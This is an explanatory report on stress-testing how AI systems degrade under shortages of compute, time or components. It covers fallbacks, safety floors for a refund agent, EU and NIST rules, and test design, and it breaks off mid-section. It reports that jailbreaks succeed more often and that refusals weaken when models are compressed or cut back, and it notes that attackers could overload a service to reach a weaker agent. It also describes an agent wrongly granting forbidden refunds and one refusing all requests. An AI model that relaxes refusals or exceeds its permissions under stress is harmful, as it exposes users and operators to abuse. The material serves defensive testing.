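# Testing how AI systems degrade and fall back when compute, time or components run short

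## What graceful degradation means for an AI system

A system degrades gracefully when it loses function in steps that its designers chose in advance, keeps its most important properties longest, and alerts the people who depend on it to what they have lost. The idea long predates AI. A building on emergency power may run its lifts slowly and dim its corridors while keeping the fire alarms on, and a video service on a poor connection sends a blurrier picture rather than none. Each of these reduced states is a degraded mode if someone has defined it and the conditions for entering and leaving it.

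AI systems need such modes because they often run short of resources or lose components. Demand for a chatbot can outgrow the processors that serve it, a phone can lack the memory for a full-sized model, and the database that an automated assistant consults can go offline. Developers usually test their systems without these shortages. A degradation test imposes a shortage on purpose and measures what the system can still do.

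### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which a service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

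Suppose a company uses an automated system to pay its foreign suppliers, and the credential the system uses to fetch exchange rates expires on Sunday night. The expired credential is the fault, and it lies dormant until the system needs a rate. On Monday morning the rate service rejects the first request, and because the program is badly written, it keeps Friday's rate in memory under Monday's date. That wrong value is the error. If no foreign invoice falls due and an engineer renews the credential by evening, the error disappears without causing harm. If an invoice does fall due, the system pays the wrong amount, which is the failure. The wrong payment is then an external fault for the supplier's accounting software, and this is how problems spread from one system to the next.

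A tester can work at each of these points by expiring the credential, inspecting the value in memory, and counting the wrong payments. A tester who only counted wrong payments would pass this system on any day without a foreign invoice.

It also matters whether anyone hears of the failure. An explicit failure returns an error message; a silent failure returns a plausible but wrong result, as the payment system did. (Older engineering texts use the second term differently. For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, and their name for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled".)

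### Three curves

Systems differ in how their performance changes as stress increases, such as when more people use them at once or more parts break. A fault-tolerant system maintains its performance up to the limit its designers planned for, because spare components or repeated calculations compensate for the faults, and users notice nothing. A gracefully degrading system loses performance in steps, and each step is a defined mode. A brittle system maintains its performance until it drops suddenly.

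Fault-tolerant and brittle systems show the same performance curve until the point of sudden collapse, so a test that stops at moderate stress cannot tell them apart. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that automatically compensates for faults can conceal the gradual loss of its own spares. A system with two of its three duplicate components broken still performs as well as new but is one fault away from collapse. Testers therefore have to record both the system's performance and how much reserve remains.

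A gradual decline is also not graceful if nobody planned how it would happen. Each internal service in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, used to cut its own work when overloaded. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a load spike of under ten minutes that hit one data centre. A service that ran models for several parts of the product protected itself and stayed up. The services that depended on it kept calling it, errors spread, and the relevance of search results fell by 1.11 points on Bing's scale. The share of repeated queries that received identical responses dropped from about 90% to about 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

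Microsoft then added a controller that moves the whole product between six states, ranging from normal operation to the most severe cuts. Engineers validate each state beforehand. In the more severe states, a ranking model examines fewer documents and, as the cuts deepen, runs with fewer layers (the successive stages of its calculation). Relevance now falls by less than 0.5 points even under sustained load more than twice the usual peak. The gain came more from having few enough states to test them all than from clever cuts.

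### How a model answers a request, and what can run short

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Hallie (2026), writing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers fixed by training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

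The system first processes the prompt, which contains the user's question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation. The processor handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. When the processor can't do this arithmetic fast enough, requests queue. The operator can shorten prompts by leaving out documents or old conversation, or admit fewer requests.

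When a model writes its answer, memory speed limits how fast it can go, because for every new token the processor must read the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate values for all earlier tokens. Memory capacity also limits how many people one chip can serve at once. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) calculate this second limit for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*. The model has 32 layers, each with 8 "heads" that store two lists of 128 numbers per token. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 128 KiB at 16 bits each, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes up 512 MiB. On a 24 GB graphics processor, the weights take about 16 GB, which leaves room for 15 such prompts. If 90% of every prompt is the same opening text and the software stores it once, 139 fit. Both figures are upper bounds,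 since real systems need some memory for other things.

The operator's other option is to reduce numerical precision. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains that quantisation, storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, reduces both the space they occupy and the data that must move for each token. By the arithmetic above, going from 16 bits to 8 for both weights and cache would leave 16 GB for prompts. Each prompt would need 256 MiB, so nearly 60 would fit instead of 15. The drawback is that quantisation slightly rounds every number the model uses.

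Many current models write out their working before they answer, in reasoning tokens that the user often does not see. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. The scarce resources here are time and money, and one way for the operator to save both is a hard cap, which stops generation at a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI warns that generation can reach the cap before any visible answer appears. The response then has the status "incomplete", which makes the failure explicit.

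The softer control is an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it a behavioural signal and not a strict budget, and it affects the model's actions as well as its reasoning. At the lowest setting, in long agent prompts, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. An answer can look exactly the same whether or not the model completed the check, so lowering the effort can produce silent failures where the hard cap produces explicit ones.

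An agent is a language model that can act by using tools, such as a web search or a payment. The model writes a structured request for a tool, and a surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the task ends. Each step lengthens the prompt and fills more of the cache. Tools can also lose their connection, have expired credentials or reply slowly. When resources run short, an operator can limit the number of steps, withdraw tools, reuse old results or hand the job to a smaller model. A token cap applies to each request separately and does not limit the total across all steps, as Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* points out. An agent with a cap of 10,000 tokens that calls its model 30 times can still generate 300,000.

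### When a check or a component is unavailable

Most deployed systems have some check on what the model does, such as a filter for harmful text, a list of permitted actions, or a person who approves payments. These checks can also run short of time or computing power. If a filter times out, the system either lets the text through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

Failing closed is usually safe for a payment, but not for an electric door lock in a burning building. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate terms for preventing damage and preserving security. In *fail safe*, a system shuts down functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, though it may let an intruder in. In *fail secure*, the shutdown preserves security, though it may cause damage. *Fail soft*, the selective shutdown of non-essential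 functions, is the NIST term closest to graceful degradation. An operator has to choose between failing open and failing closed for each check, based on which mistake would do more harm.

A safe state is a condition that the system can reach and hold, and in which it does no further harm. For a chatbot, stopping with a notice is usually enough. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both of them wrong, and a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. If a clean stop depends on the model planning the clean-up, the system can't reach that safe state when the model itself has failed.

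A fallback is what a system switches to when it can't work normally: a smaller model, a simpler procedure, a person, or a stop. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a complete chain of fallbacks for a solar telescope at a remote site. Normally, agents that use a remote language model run the observations. After three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second limit, the system switches to a local mode within a minute. In this mode, the agents that interpret incoming data produce bare summaries without a model. A smaller on-site model is meant to make the decisions, but the site still lacks the hardware to test it. If the local model also fails, the telescope's original rule-based program takes over, and after that a human observer.

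The system returns to normal operation after one successful call to the remote model. On an unreliable connection, this could make it switch repeatedly between normal and fallback modes, so requiring several successful calls would make the design more robust. The system falls back when the model fails to respond, but not when it responds badly. To catch bad responses, separate software validates every command before the telescope executes it.

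### Why AI systems differ from ordinary software

Ordinary software can also fail unnoticed, but a language model can keep producing fluent text after the system around it has stopped working properly. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents this in a personal assistant that he ran for several months. In one incident, a logging bug saved a web server's error page in place of the day's news items. The model turned the error text into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Every automated test kept passing. Wu collected 22 silent incidents over eight weeks, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. He studied a single system and included only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a while, so the figure may not hold for other agents, but it shows how little conventional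 tests help with this kind of failure.

Agents also have trouble noticing when their tools fail without an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they treated explicit errors as a problem in 91% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 59%. People watching an agent may miss failures too. *The cognitive companion* (2026) notes that an agent stuck in a loop keeps generating text, which its operators may mistake for productive work.

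Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the service stayed up. One came from code written to fix an earlier mismatch in numerical precision, which had sometimes dropped the most likely next token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

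A case from spring 2026 is closer to deliberate degradation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered its coding agent's default effort to shorten long waits, then reversed the change about a month later after users complained. A separate change, also meant to reduce delays, had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent kept acting with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. That change had passed code reviews and several layers of automated tests. More generally, *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists cut-off text, weaker fallback models and aggressive reuse of stored answers as savings that make a system less correct without triggering an alert.

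The other difference is that a model's safe behaviour comes from training rather than explicit rules in code. Engineers can read the line of code that sets a spending limit in a payment program and establish that it holds at any load. A model generates its refusal to help with a crime token by token, from the same weights as its cooking advice. The model learns even its response to an effort setting in training, as Hallie explains. Developers can train and measure such behaviour, but no specification guarantees that what they measured with ample reasoning and full precision will persist with less of either. Wu ran into a harmless version of this when a model instructed to use a fixed layout occasionally left out a line, and the program reading its output had been written as if that could not happen.

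### Usefulness and safety

Usefulness and safety therefore need to be measured separately. Usefulness is how well the system does the work people want, for instance the share of tasks it completes correctly and on time. Safety is how reliably it avoids harm when harm is possible, by refusing dangerous requests, staying within its permissions and not taking irreversible actions without enough information. A system that has halted, for example, carries out no dangerous requests but is useless. Operators' usual dashboards mostly measure usefulness. Risvik and colleagues recommend five measures for judging degradation: availability, quality, stability, speed of recovery and capacity saved. None of these would show a rise in harmful output.

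A hypothetical system completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks and refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests when it is not under stress. Under stress, it might complete only 45 tasks but still refuse 97 dangerous requests. Safety would then have held up longer than usefulness, which is the aim of graceful degradation. This outcome is most plausible when the protection sits outside the model, as with the telescope's command checks. The system might instead complete 45 tasks and refuse only 50 dangerous requests. Safety and usefulness would then have fallen together, as one would expect if the model had become worse at understanding what it reads. This is bad, but an operator who monitors only usefulness would still see that something is wrong.

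The third possibility is that the system completes 88 tasks and refuses 60 requests. Safety has fallen first, and the usefulness score barely shows it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports real cases among compressed models, where a team could see acceptable quality scores and still approve a model whose refusals had materially weakened.

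## Deciding what must survive and what may be given up

Whether a fall from 90 completed tasks to 45 is acceptable depends on what the operator committed to providing. The operator should write that down before anyone runs a test, because it is tempting to set each limit just below the system's score once the results are known.

AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends a similar order in its guide on robustness. Developers first set requirements and metrics, then plan experiments, run them, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, they return to the step where they can fix the problem. AESIA lets developers choose some threshold values during development, which makes sense when they are tuning a model for accuracy but defeats the purpose of a limit that protects people.

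### Writing the requirements

Seven properties cover most systems built on a language model: accuracy, speed, coverage (the share of requests the system settles itself), refusal of harmful requests, privacy, honesty about what it can do and has done, and whether a person can stop it. Each must be defined as something a tester can count. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's voluntary risk management framework, gives "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as a sample requirement. That is too general to count, so a tester could instead count the conversations in which one customer sees another's address. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, so that properties that are hard to test stay on the list.

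Ranking the properties determines what the system gives up first. Preventing irreversible harm matters most, so the system should let an answer take a few minutes longer before it risks leaking someone's address. The ability to stop the system also belongs near the top, since operators rely on it once some other property has failed. Coverage usually belongs at the bottom, because a system that does fewer things properly is easier to trust than one that does everything a bit worse. An emergency line is an exception, because an unanswered call may be the worst outcome.

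Each property then gets a floor, the lowest value the operator will accept. Sampling can't prove that a system meets a floor of zero failures. If 30,000 test conversations produce no leaks, the operator can be 95% confident only that leaks occur in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 conversations. If that rate is too high, ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the rule, for instance by letting the agent open only the logged-in customer's records.

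The operator defines what the system may still do in each degraded mode and the conditions for entering and leaving that mode. These conditions should rest on measurements made outside the model, since a model that has begun to fail may not produce a warning. *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends measuring each stage of an agent's work separately: fetching context, running the model, using tools and writing the response. Timing only whole requests can reveal a slowdown but not its source. AWS also suggests an alarm when an agent has filled 80% of its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, because an agent that runs out can get worse without producing an error. AWS warns that fixed alarm levels either go off during routine changes in traffic or miss a slow decline. Its more advanced designs combine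 several signals into one.

Finally, the operator decides what to tell people. Users need to know what the system currently can't do and how else to get it done, and staff need to know which mode is running and why. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of systems that degrade "gracefully and transparently" while alerting human supervisors.

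One of AESIA's examples shows how easily a system can hide missing information. An AI system that evaluates employees for promotion lacks information about some of them. AESIA proposes that it alert staff to the gaps and also offer an alternative list with estimates in place of the missing evaluations. This list looks complete although part of it is guesswork, so it should mark which evaluations are estimates.

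### Example: an agent that can issue refunds

For example, an online shoe shop might have an agent that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The figures are invented, and a real shop would derive its own from its losses and staffing. The shop gets 600 requests an hour at peak times, and its staff can settle 180 an hour, day and night. The table ranks the properties from most to least important.

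| | Full | Shorter reasoning | Read-only | Handover to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent may do** | Answer, look up orders, refund up to €200 | The same, but refund only up to €50 | Answer and look up orders | Nothing; a simple form takes the request |
| **Stopping** | Within 5 seconds of the command, in every test | Same | Same | Same |
| **Privacy:** conversations showing another customer's data | None | None | None | None |
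| **Refusal** of forbidden requests | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100%, as the form can't grant any |
| **Honesty:** replies that correctly state what the agent can do and has done | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100%, as the notice is fixed |
| **Accuracy** | 95% of answers and decisions correct | 92% | 92% | 99% of requests reach staff with the right order attached |
| **Speed** | 95% of replies within 30 seconds | Same | Same | Staff reply within 8 hours |
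| **Coverage:** requests settled without staff | 80% | 70% | 50% | 0%, but the form records every request |

The minimum standards for stopping, privacy, refusal and honesty never drop. The shop meets them by taking work away from the agent, starting with large refunds, then all refunds, then everything else.

The lower refund limit also reduces losses if the agent falls below its refusal floor and nobody notices. Suppose ten customers an hour ask for refunds that the rules forbid, such as money for shoes they never sent back. If the agent refuses 99% of these requests, an average of 2.4 succeed per day, costing the shop at most €480 at the €200 limit. If shorter reasoning cut refusals to 90%, 24 would succeed. That could cost €4,800 a day at the €200 limit but only €1,200 at the €50 limit, provided that the payment software enforces the limit and the model can't override it. The lower limit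 also gives fraudsters less reason to overload the service in the hope of reaching a weaker agent.

The coverage floors depend on staffing, so any plan for people to take over has to be checked against how many requests they can handle. Here, staff can handle 180 an hour. At peak load, full mode leaves them 120 requests an hour and shorter reasoning leaves them 180. Read-only mode leaves 300, so the queue grows by 120 an hour, and in handover mode it grows by 420. Staff can clear 1,440 requests in eight hours. Starting from an empty queue, the shop can therefore stay in read-only mode for 12 hours before it breaks its promise to reply within eight hours, but in handover mode for less than three and a half. A shop that expects longer outages needs extra staff on call or a longer promised reply time.

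The agent switches to shorter reasoning when the 95th-percentile reply time has stayed above 20 seconds for two minutes, which leaves a margin before the 30-second limit. It returns to full mode once that time has stayed below 10 seconds for 15 minutes. The gap between the two conditions stops the agent from switching back and forth, which is the weakness of the solar telescope's single-call return.

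The agent switches to read-only mode, in which it can't make payments, after three failed calls in a row to the payment service. To check whether the agent has become too lenient, the shop also sends it 20 forbidden refund requests from dummy accounts every hour, and switches it to read-only mode if it grants two or more. A threshold of one would trigger too often, since an agent refusing exactly 99% of forbidden requests, the required minimum, would still grant at least one in about 18% of hours. It would grant two or more in only about 2% of hours. If the refusal rate fell to 90%, the test would detect the drop in about 61% of hours, so usually within two hours. A smaller drop, such as to 97%, could go unnoticed for much longer.

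The agent switches to handover mode when the model fails to answer three times in a row, when the order database is down, or when a staff member stops it. A person must check any payments that were under way when it switched before the agent can issue refunds again. Each refund has a unique number so that the payment service can reject duplicates.

In read-only mode, a customer who wants a refund reads: "I can see your order, but I can't issue refunds at the moment. I've passed your request to a colleague, who will reply by 6 pm." In shorter-reasoning mode, the agent tells customers only that refunds above €50 go to a person. Customers don't need the details of the agent's reasoning budget, but staff do, and the staff screen shows the current mode and what triggered it.

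### When stopping does harm

The shop can keep its safety floors fixed because stopping does little harm. A customer who waits eight hours for a refund is annoyed but still gets the money. The agent therefore has a safe state, in which no payment is half-finished and every open request is in the staff queue.

Other systems have no safe state, because harm keeps growing while they wait. Whether a hospital infusion pump has one depends on the drug. Pausing a vitamin drip for ten minutes is harmless, but pausing a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure can kill them.

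There are two views of what to do when no safe state exists. One is that the system should keep its safety floors fixed and reduce what it does until it meets them, even if that means doing nothing. AESIA's general advice is closer to this view. When a system's robustness is in doubt, AESIA advises that the system alert the people responsible and shut itself down if they don't respond within a time established as safe. AESIA reasons that avoiding the very worst outcomes is easier than making sure every part always works.

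The opposing view is that stopping a service also harms people, so an operator must sometimes accept more risk to keep it running. AESIA's guide also has a case that fits this view, in which a system helps police assess complaints that citizens must be able to file at any station at any time. AESIA spreads the system across several data centres so that a failure at one doesn't suspend the service. This makes the dilemma rarer but doesn't resolve it, since all the sites could fail together.

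Parts of NIST's framework are also compatible with the second view. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts an international standard's definition of safety, which requires that a system not lead, under defined conditions, to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Switching off a medical system can create such a state. NIST's playbook page *Manage* describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice.

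Suppose an emergency call centre uses a model to sort waiting callers by urgency. In one bad hour, 100 callers have life-threatening emergencies. The full model would wrongly put 1 of them far down the queue, and a weaker backup would do that to 4. The operator has set a fixed floor of at most 2 such errors, so it must switch the backup off. If the centre then takes calls in order of arrival and 15 of the 100 wait dangerously long, switching off puts 11 more people at risk than the backup would have. If trained staff with a printed checklist would misplace only 3, switching off is slightly better. The operator should compare the backup with whatever would replace it, so it has to measure the checklist's error rate as well as the backup's.

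Defenders of fixed floors can reply that the figure of 4 comes from tests. During a real emergency nobody may know whether the backup is misplacing 4 callers or 40, because a wrongly sorted queue looks the same as a correct one. They can also argue that almost any company can call its service essential in its busiest week, and that people deciding in the middle of an outage will be under pressure to keep the service running.

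These are good reasons to decide early, but they don't show that stopping is always right. A sensible compromise is to define an emergency mode in advance, with its own lower floor, evidence that the alternative is worse, a time limit, and a named person who can authorise it. The call centre would set the floor for this mode at 4 or 5 misplaced callers in 100, and would still shut the backup down if spot checks found more.

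The case for accepting more risk is also limited mostly to accuracy and to acting on incomplete information. An ambulance service gains nothing when its model becomes more likely to explain how to make a poison, and it rarely gains from losing the ability to stop the model. The minimum standards for refusing harmful requests and for keeping the model under human control can stay fixed even in an emergency.

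At the other extreme, a system might respond to stress by refusing everything. If the shoe shop's agent answered all 600 requests an hour with "I can't help with that", it would meet its floors for refusal and privacy but fail its coverage floors. In handover mode the agent doesn't settle any requests either, but the form records each one, the customer knows what will happen next and a person picks it up. An agent that refuses everything goes straight from full service to none, and customers can't tell whether they broke a rule or the system failed. The agent may even have lost the ability to tell a forbidden request from an ordinary one, yet it would still pass a test that counted only refusals.

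### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15* page). Redundancy is one way to achieve this, and it "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it goes outside preset boundaries (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The people who oversee a high-risk system must also have a stop button or a similar way to halt it "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14* page).

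None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I is now 2 August 2028. The amendment's preamble, in a text from the Council of the European Union, refers to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need to comply. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

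Article 15 would probably never apply to the shoe shop's agent. The law firm Arthur Cox's list of Annex III areas includes critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not ordinary retail. An agent that decided housing benefit claims could well be covered.

Article 15 leaves most of the difficult choices to covered providers. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" but doesn't set a number, list faults to test or rank properties. The word "may" makes fail-safe plans optional. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require separate figures for degraded modes, so a provider could publish the full model's accuracy and leave out the backup's. High-risk systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but it is unclear whether a planned mode with lower accuracy meets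 that requirement. Article 14 doesn't explain what counts as a safe state when stopping the system itself does harm.

Some of this may become clearer. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, and the amended Act calls for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will follow.

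### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST's framework comes closer to addressing degradation directly. It describes resilient systems as ones that can withstand unexpected events, or that keep their functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Under Measure 2.6, organisations should demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that any failure will be a safe one, above all when the system has to work outside its "knowledge limits". Organisations should also measure how quickly they respond to failures. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems, which matters to anyone whose agent depends on another company's model.

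The framework doesn't define failing safely. The phrase about knowledge limits mainly suggests unfamiliar questions, but a model can also fail on familiar ones when it has too little time or memory. Measure 2.3 is a better basis for degradation tests because it calls for evidence from conditions similar to deployment. If a system will run on a smaller model at busy times, those conditions include the smaller model.

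NIST leaves the thresholds to human judgement and lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk. It also acknowledges that analysing a trade-off doesn't settle how to resolve it. A hospital and a shoe shop can therefore use the same framework, but a company with a high risk tolerance can also satisfy Measure 2.6 with a system that its customers would consider unsafe.

NIST is now revising the framework. The notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists changes that the White House requested in July 2025, such as removing references to misinformation and climate change, but none concerns failing safely. The planned guidance for critical infrastructure is more relevant. In an April 2026 note, Sheh and Stanley list graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among that sector's stringent requirements and promise practical, measurable steps, but they don't yet set any thresholds.

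## Building a controlled stress test

Once an operator has set a floor for each property, a stress test can show how severe a shortage the system can tolerate before it drops below any of those floors. The tester runs the same tasks with and without the shortage, keeps everything else equal and attributes any difference in the results to the shortage. That attribution is easy to get wrong, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs even without a shortage.

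### Choosing the stresses

The tester lists what the system depends on and decides how to reduce each item, by how much and for how long. A permanent loss lasts until someone repairs it, a brief loss ends by itself, and an intermittent loss comes and goes.

| Resource or component | How to reduce it | Levels to try | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Lower the reasoning budget | No limit, 8,000, 2,000, 500, 0 | Permanent, or brief during a load spike |
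| Time | Set a deadline | 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% of the usual reply time | Brief or intermittent |
| Numerical precision | Quantise the weights or the KV cache | 16, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 bits | Permanent |
| Active experts | Send each token through fewer of them | All, three quarters, half, a quarter | Permanent, or brief during a load spike |
| Share of the processor | Process more requests together | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 at once | Intermittent |
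| Hardware reliability | Flip bits in stored numbers | 1, 10, 100 flips per run | Brief or permanent |
| Number of tool calls | Cap the calls per task | 32, 16, 8, 4 | Permanent |
| A tool | Return errors, delays or plausible wrong values | 5%, 20%, 50%, 100% of calls | All three |
| A sensor or data link | Block it, delay it or add noise | One, two, all of a kind | All three |
| A safety filter | Make it time out | 1%, 10%, 100% of calls | All three |
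| The main model | Switch to the fallback | Each model in the chain | Brief or intermittent |

Some models contain small sub-networks called experts and save computation by sending each token through only a few of them. The levels in the experts row follow *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026). The batch sizes (requests processed together) come from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), and the caps on tool calls come from *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026). Most of the other levels are starting points that a tester should adjust to the system.

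How long a fault lasts changes what the test measures. An agent that retries after an error gets past a brief fault but wastes its calls on a permanent one. Only an intermittent fault will show whether a system keeps switching between modes.

The timing of a brief loss matters too. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave models 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak, a text that tells the model not to refuse. When they cut the active experts in Qwen1.5-MoE from four to three, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. They then made the same cut only while the model read the prompt and chose its first token, and restored all four experts for the rest of the answer. This brief cut reproduced 91% of the rise, and in a second model it reproduced 62% of that model's rise. A shortage that lasts a fraction of a second can therefore cause most of the increase in harmful answers that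 a permanent one would, if it comes at the point where the model either refuses or starts to comply, so a tester should apply brief faults at several different moments.

### Frequent faults and severe faults

With a list this long, the tester has to decide how many runs each fault gets. One option is to match how often each fault occurs in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of tool faults on public reports of software problems. Such a mix estimates how much trouble users would meet, but it includes very few rare faults. Brief and intermittent faults made up only 9 of the 1,905 that fired in that study. Public reports also undercount brief faults, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that clears by itself.

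The other option is to weight violations by severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights an agent's rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Its safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight of the violations. The paper keeps this score out of its overall reliability average, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The safety score can also hide severe violations, though to a lesser extent. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% both score 0.99.

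It is better to give every fault enough runs to measure its effect, report each result separately, and then weight the results by how often each fault occurs. Suppose time-outs make up 90% of incidents and wrong values 10%, and an agent completes 80% of tasks during time-outs and 30% when it receives wrong values. Its expected completion rate during incidents is 75%. Readers can still see the 30% and can recalculate the total if the mix of faults changes. A fault that could cause irreversible harm should get as many runs as its floor requires, however rare it is.

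An overall completion rate can hide large differences between types of fault. In Sigdel and Baral's tests, three simple agents each completed 25% of tasks overall. Each completed about half of the tasks in which a tool timed out or changed its interface, but none of those in which the tool refused authorisation or limited the rate of requests. The overall rate would not help an operator whose tools often limit requests.

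### Setting up the runs

Each stress needs several levels. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the model Qwen3 gave fewer harmful answers under the jailbreak with six experts than with its usual eight. The rate of harmful answers rose significantly only with two experts, when the model's accuracy had also collapsed. For another model, OLMoE, the rate rose by 9.5 percentage points with six experts and by 36 with four. Testing only with six experts would have made Qwen3 look safe and OLMoE only moderately affected. A single level can also be too mild to reveal differences between systems. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a fixed probability of 20%, most models scored close to the maximum.

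Four levels of shortage are a reasonable start, with at least one harsher than the operator expects. If the score drops sharply between two levels, the tester adds more between them to find where the drop begins. A final set of runs, after the tester restores the resource, shows whether the system recovers.

The tasks should be the same at every stress level. Otherwise, the stressed system might happen to get harder ones, and the tester would blame the stress for the worse results. Total attempts and tokens should also have the same caps in each condition, unless a cap is the stress being tested. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that letting a model retry failed programming problems up to five times, with gradually more randomness, did about as well as the best elaborate agent design. A system that retries automatically after a fault may get more attempts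 under stress than without it, which could hide the damage.

The test equipment can also disturb the system. A program that sits between an agent and its tools adds a little delay to every call, even when it injects no faults. The tester therefore needs a null condition, in which the equipment is in place but injects no faults, and should compare it once with the system running alone. If the results are similar, the null condition can serve as the fault-free baseline for every later comparison. Iannillo and colleagues made this check and found no significant difference in scores.

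Each task also needs repeated runs, because a model's output can vary even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. One reason is that the processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles a larger batch of requests, which changes the rounding. When Kadadekar reran 55 unstable cases, the label changed in 22 of them with standard software and in none with software whose calculations don't depend on the batch size. Testers can use such software if it matches what they will deploy, or else keep the batch size fixed and run each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs.

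But repeats don't increase the number of independent tasks. Five runs of 500 requests are still 500 requests, and treating them as 2,500 makes the result look more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that group the repeats of each question. The resulting margins of error can be more than three times as wide as those calculated without grouping, according to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). For designs with many sources of variation, the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that separate those sources and estimate how difficult each question is.

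Finally, the equipment should log every fault that fires, with the time and the call it affected, since a fault assigned to a tool that the agent never uses will not fire. The log should also include the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, so that another tester can replay the same schedule of faults.

### Measuring what survived

Two formulas cover most results. The first is retention:

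retention = score under stress ÷ score of the same system on the same tasks without stress

Retention puts usefulness and safety on the same scale. In the earlier example where safety failed first, retention is 98% for usefulness (88 ÷ 90) but only 61% for safety (60 ÷ 98). Rabanser and colleagues cap retention at 1, which makes sense for a reliability score, but a tester should also keep the uncapped value. When a stress is harmless, random variation pushes some results above 1 and others below. Capping removes only the variation above 1, so the average makes the stress look slightly harmful.

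Retention also depends on the starting point. A system that falls from 40 tasks to 38 retains 95%, while one that falls from 90 to 72 retains 80% but still completes almost twice as many tasks. Reports should therefore give the raw scores from before and after the cut in resources.

The second formula looks at individual requests:

conditional flip rate = harmful requests refused without stress but complied with under stress ÷ harmful requests refused without stress

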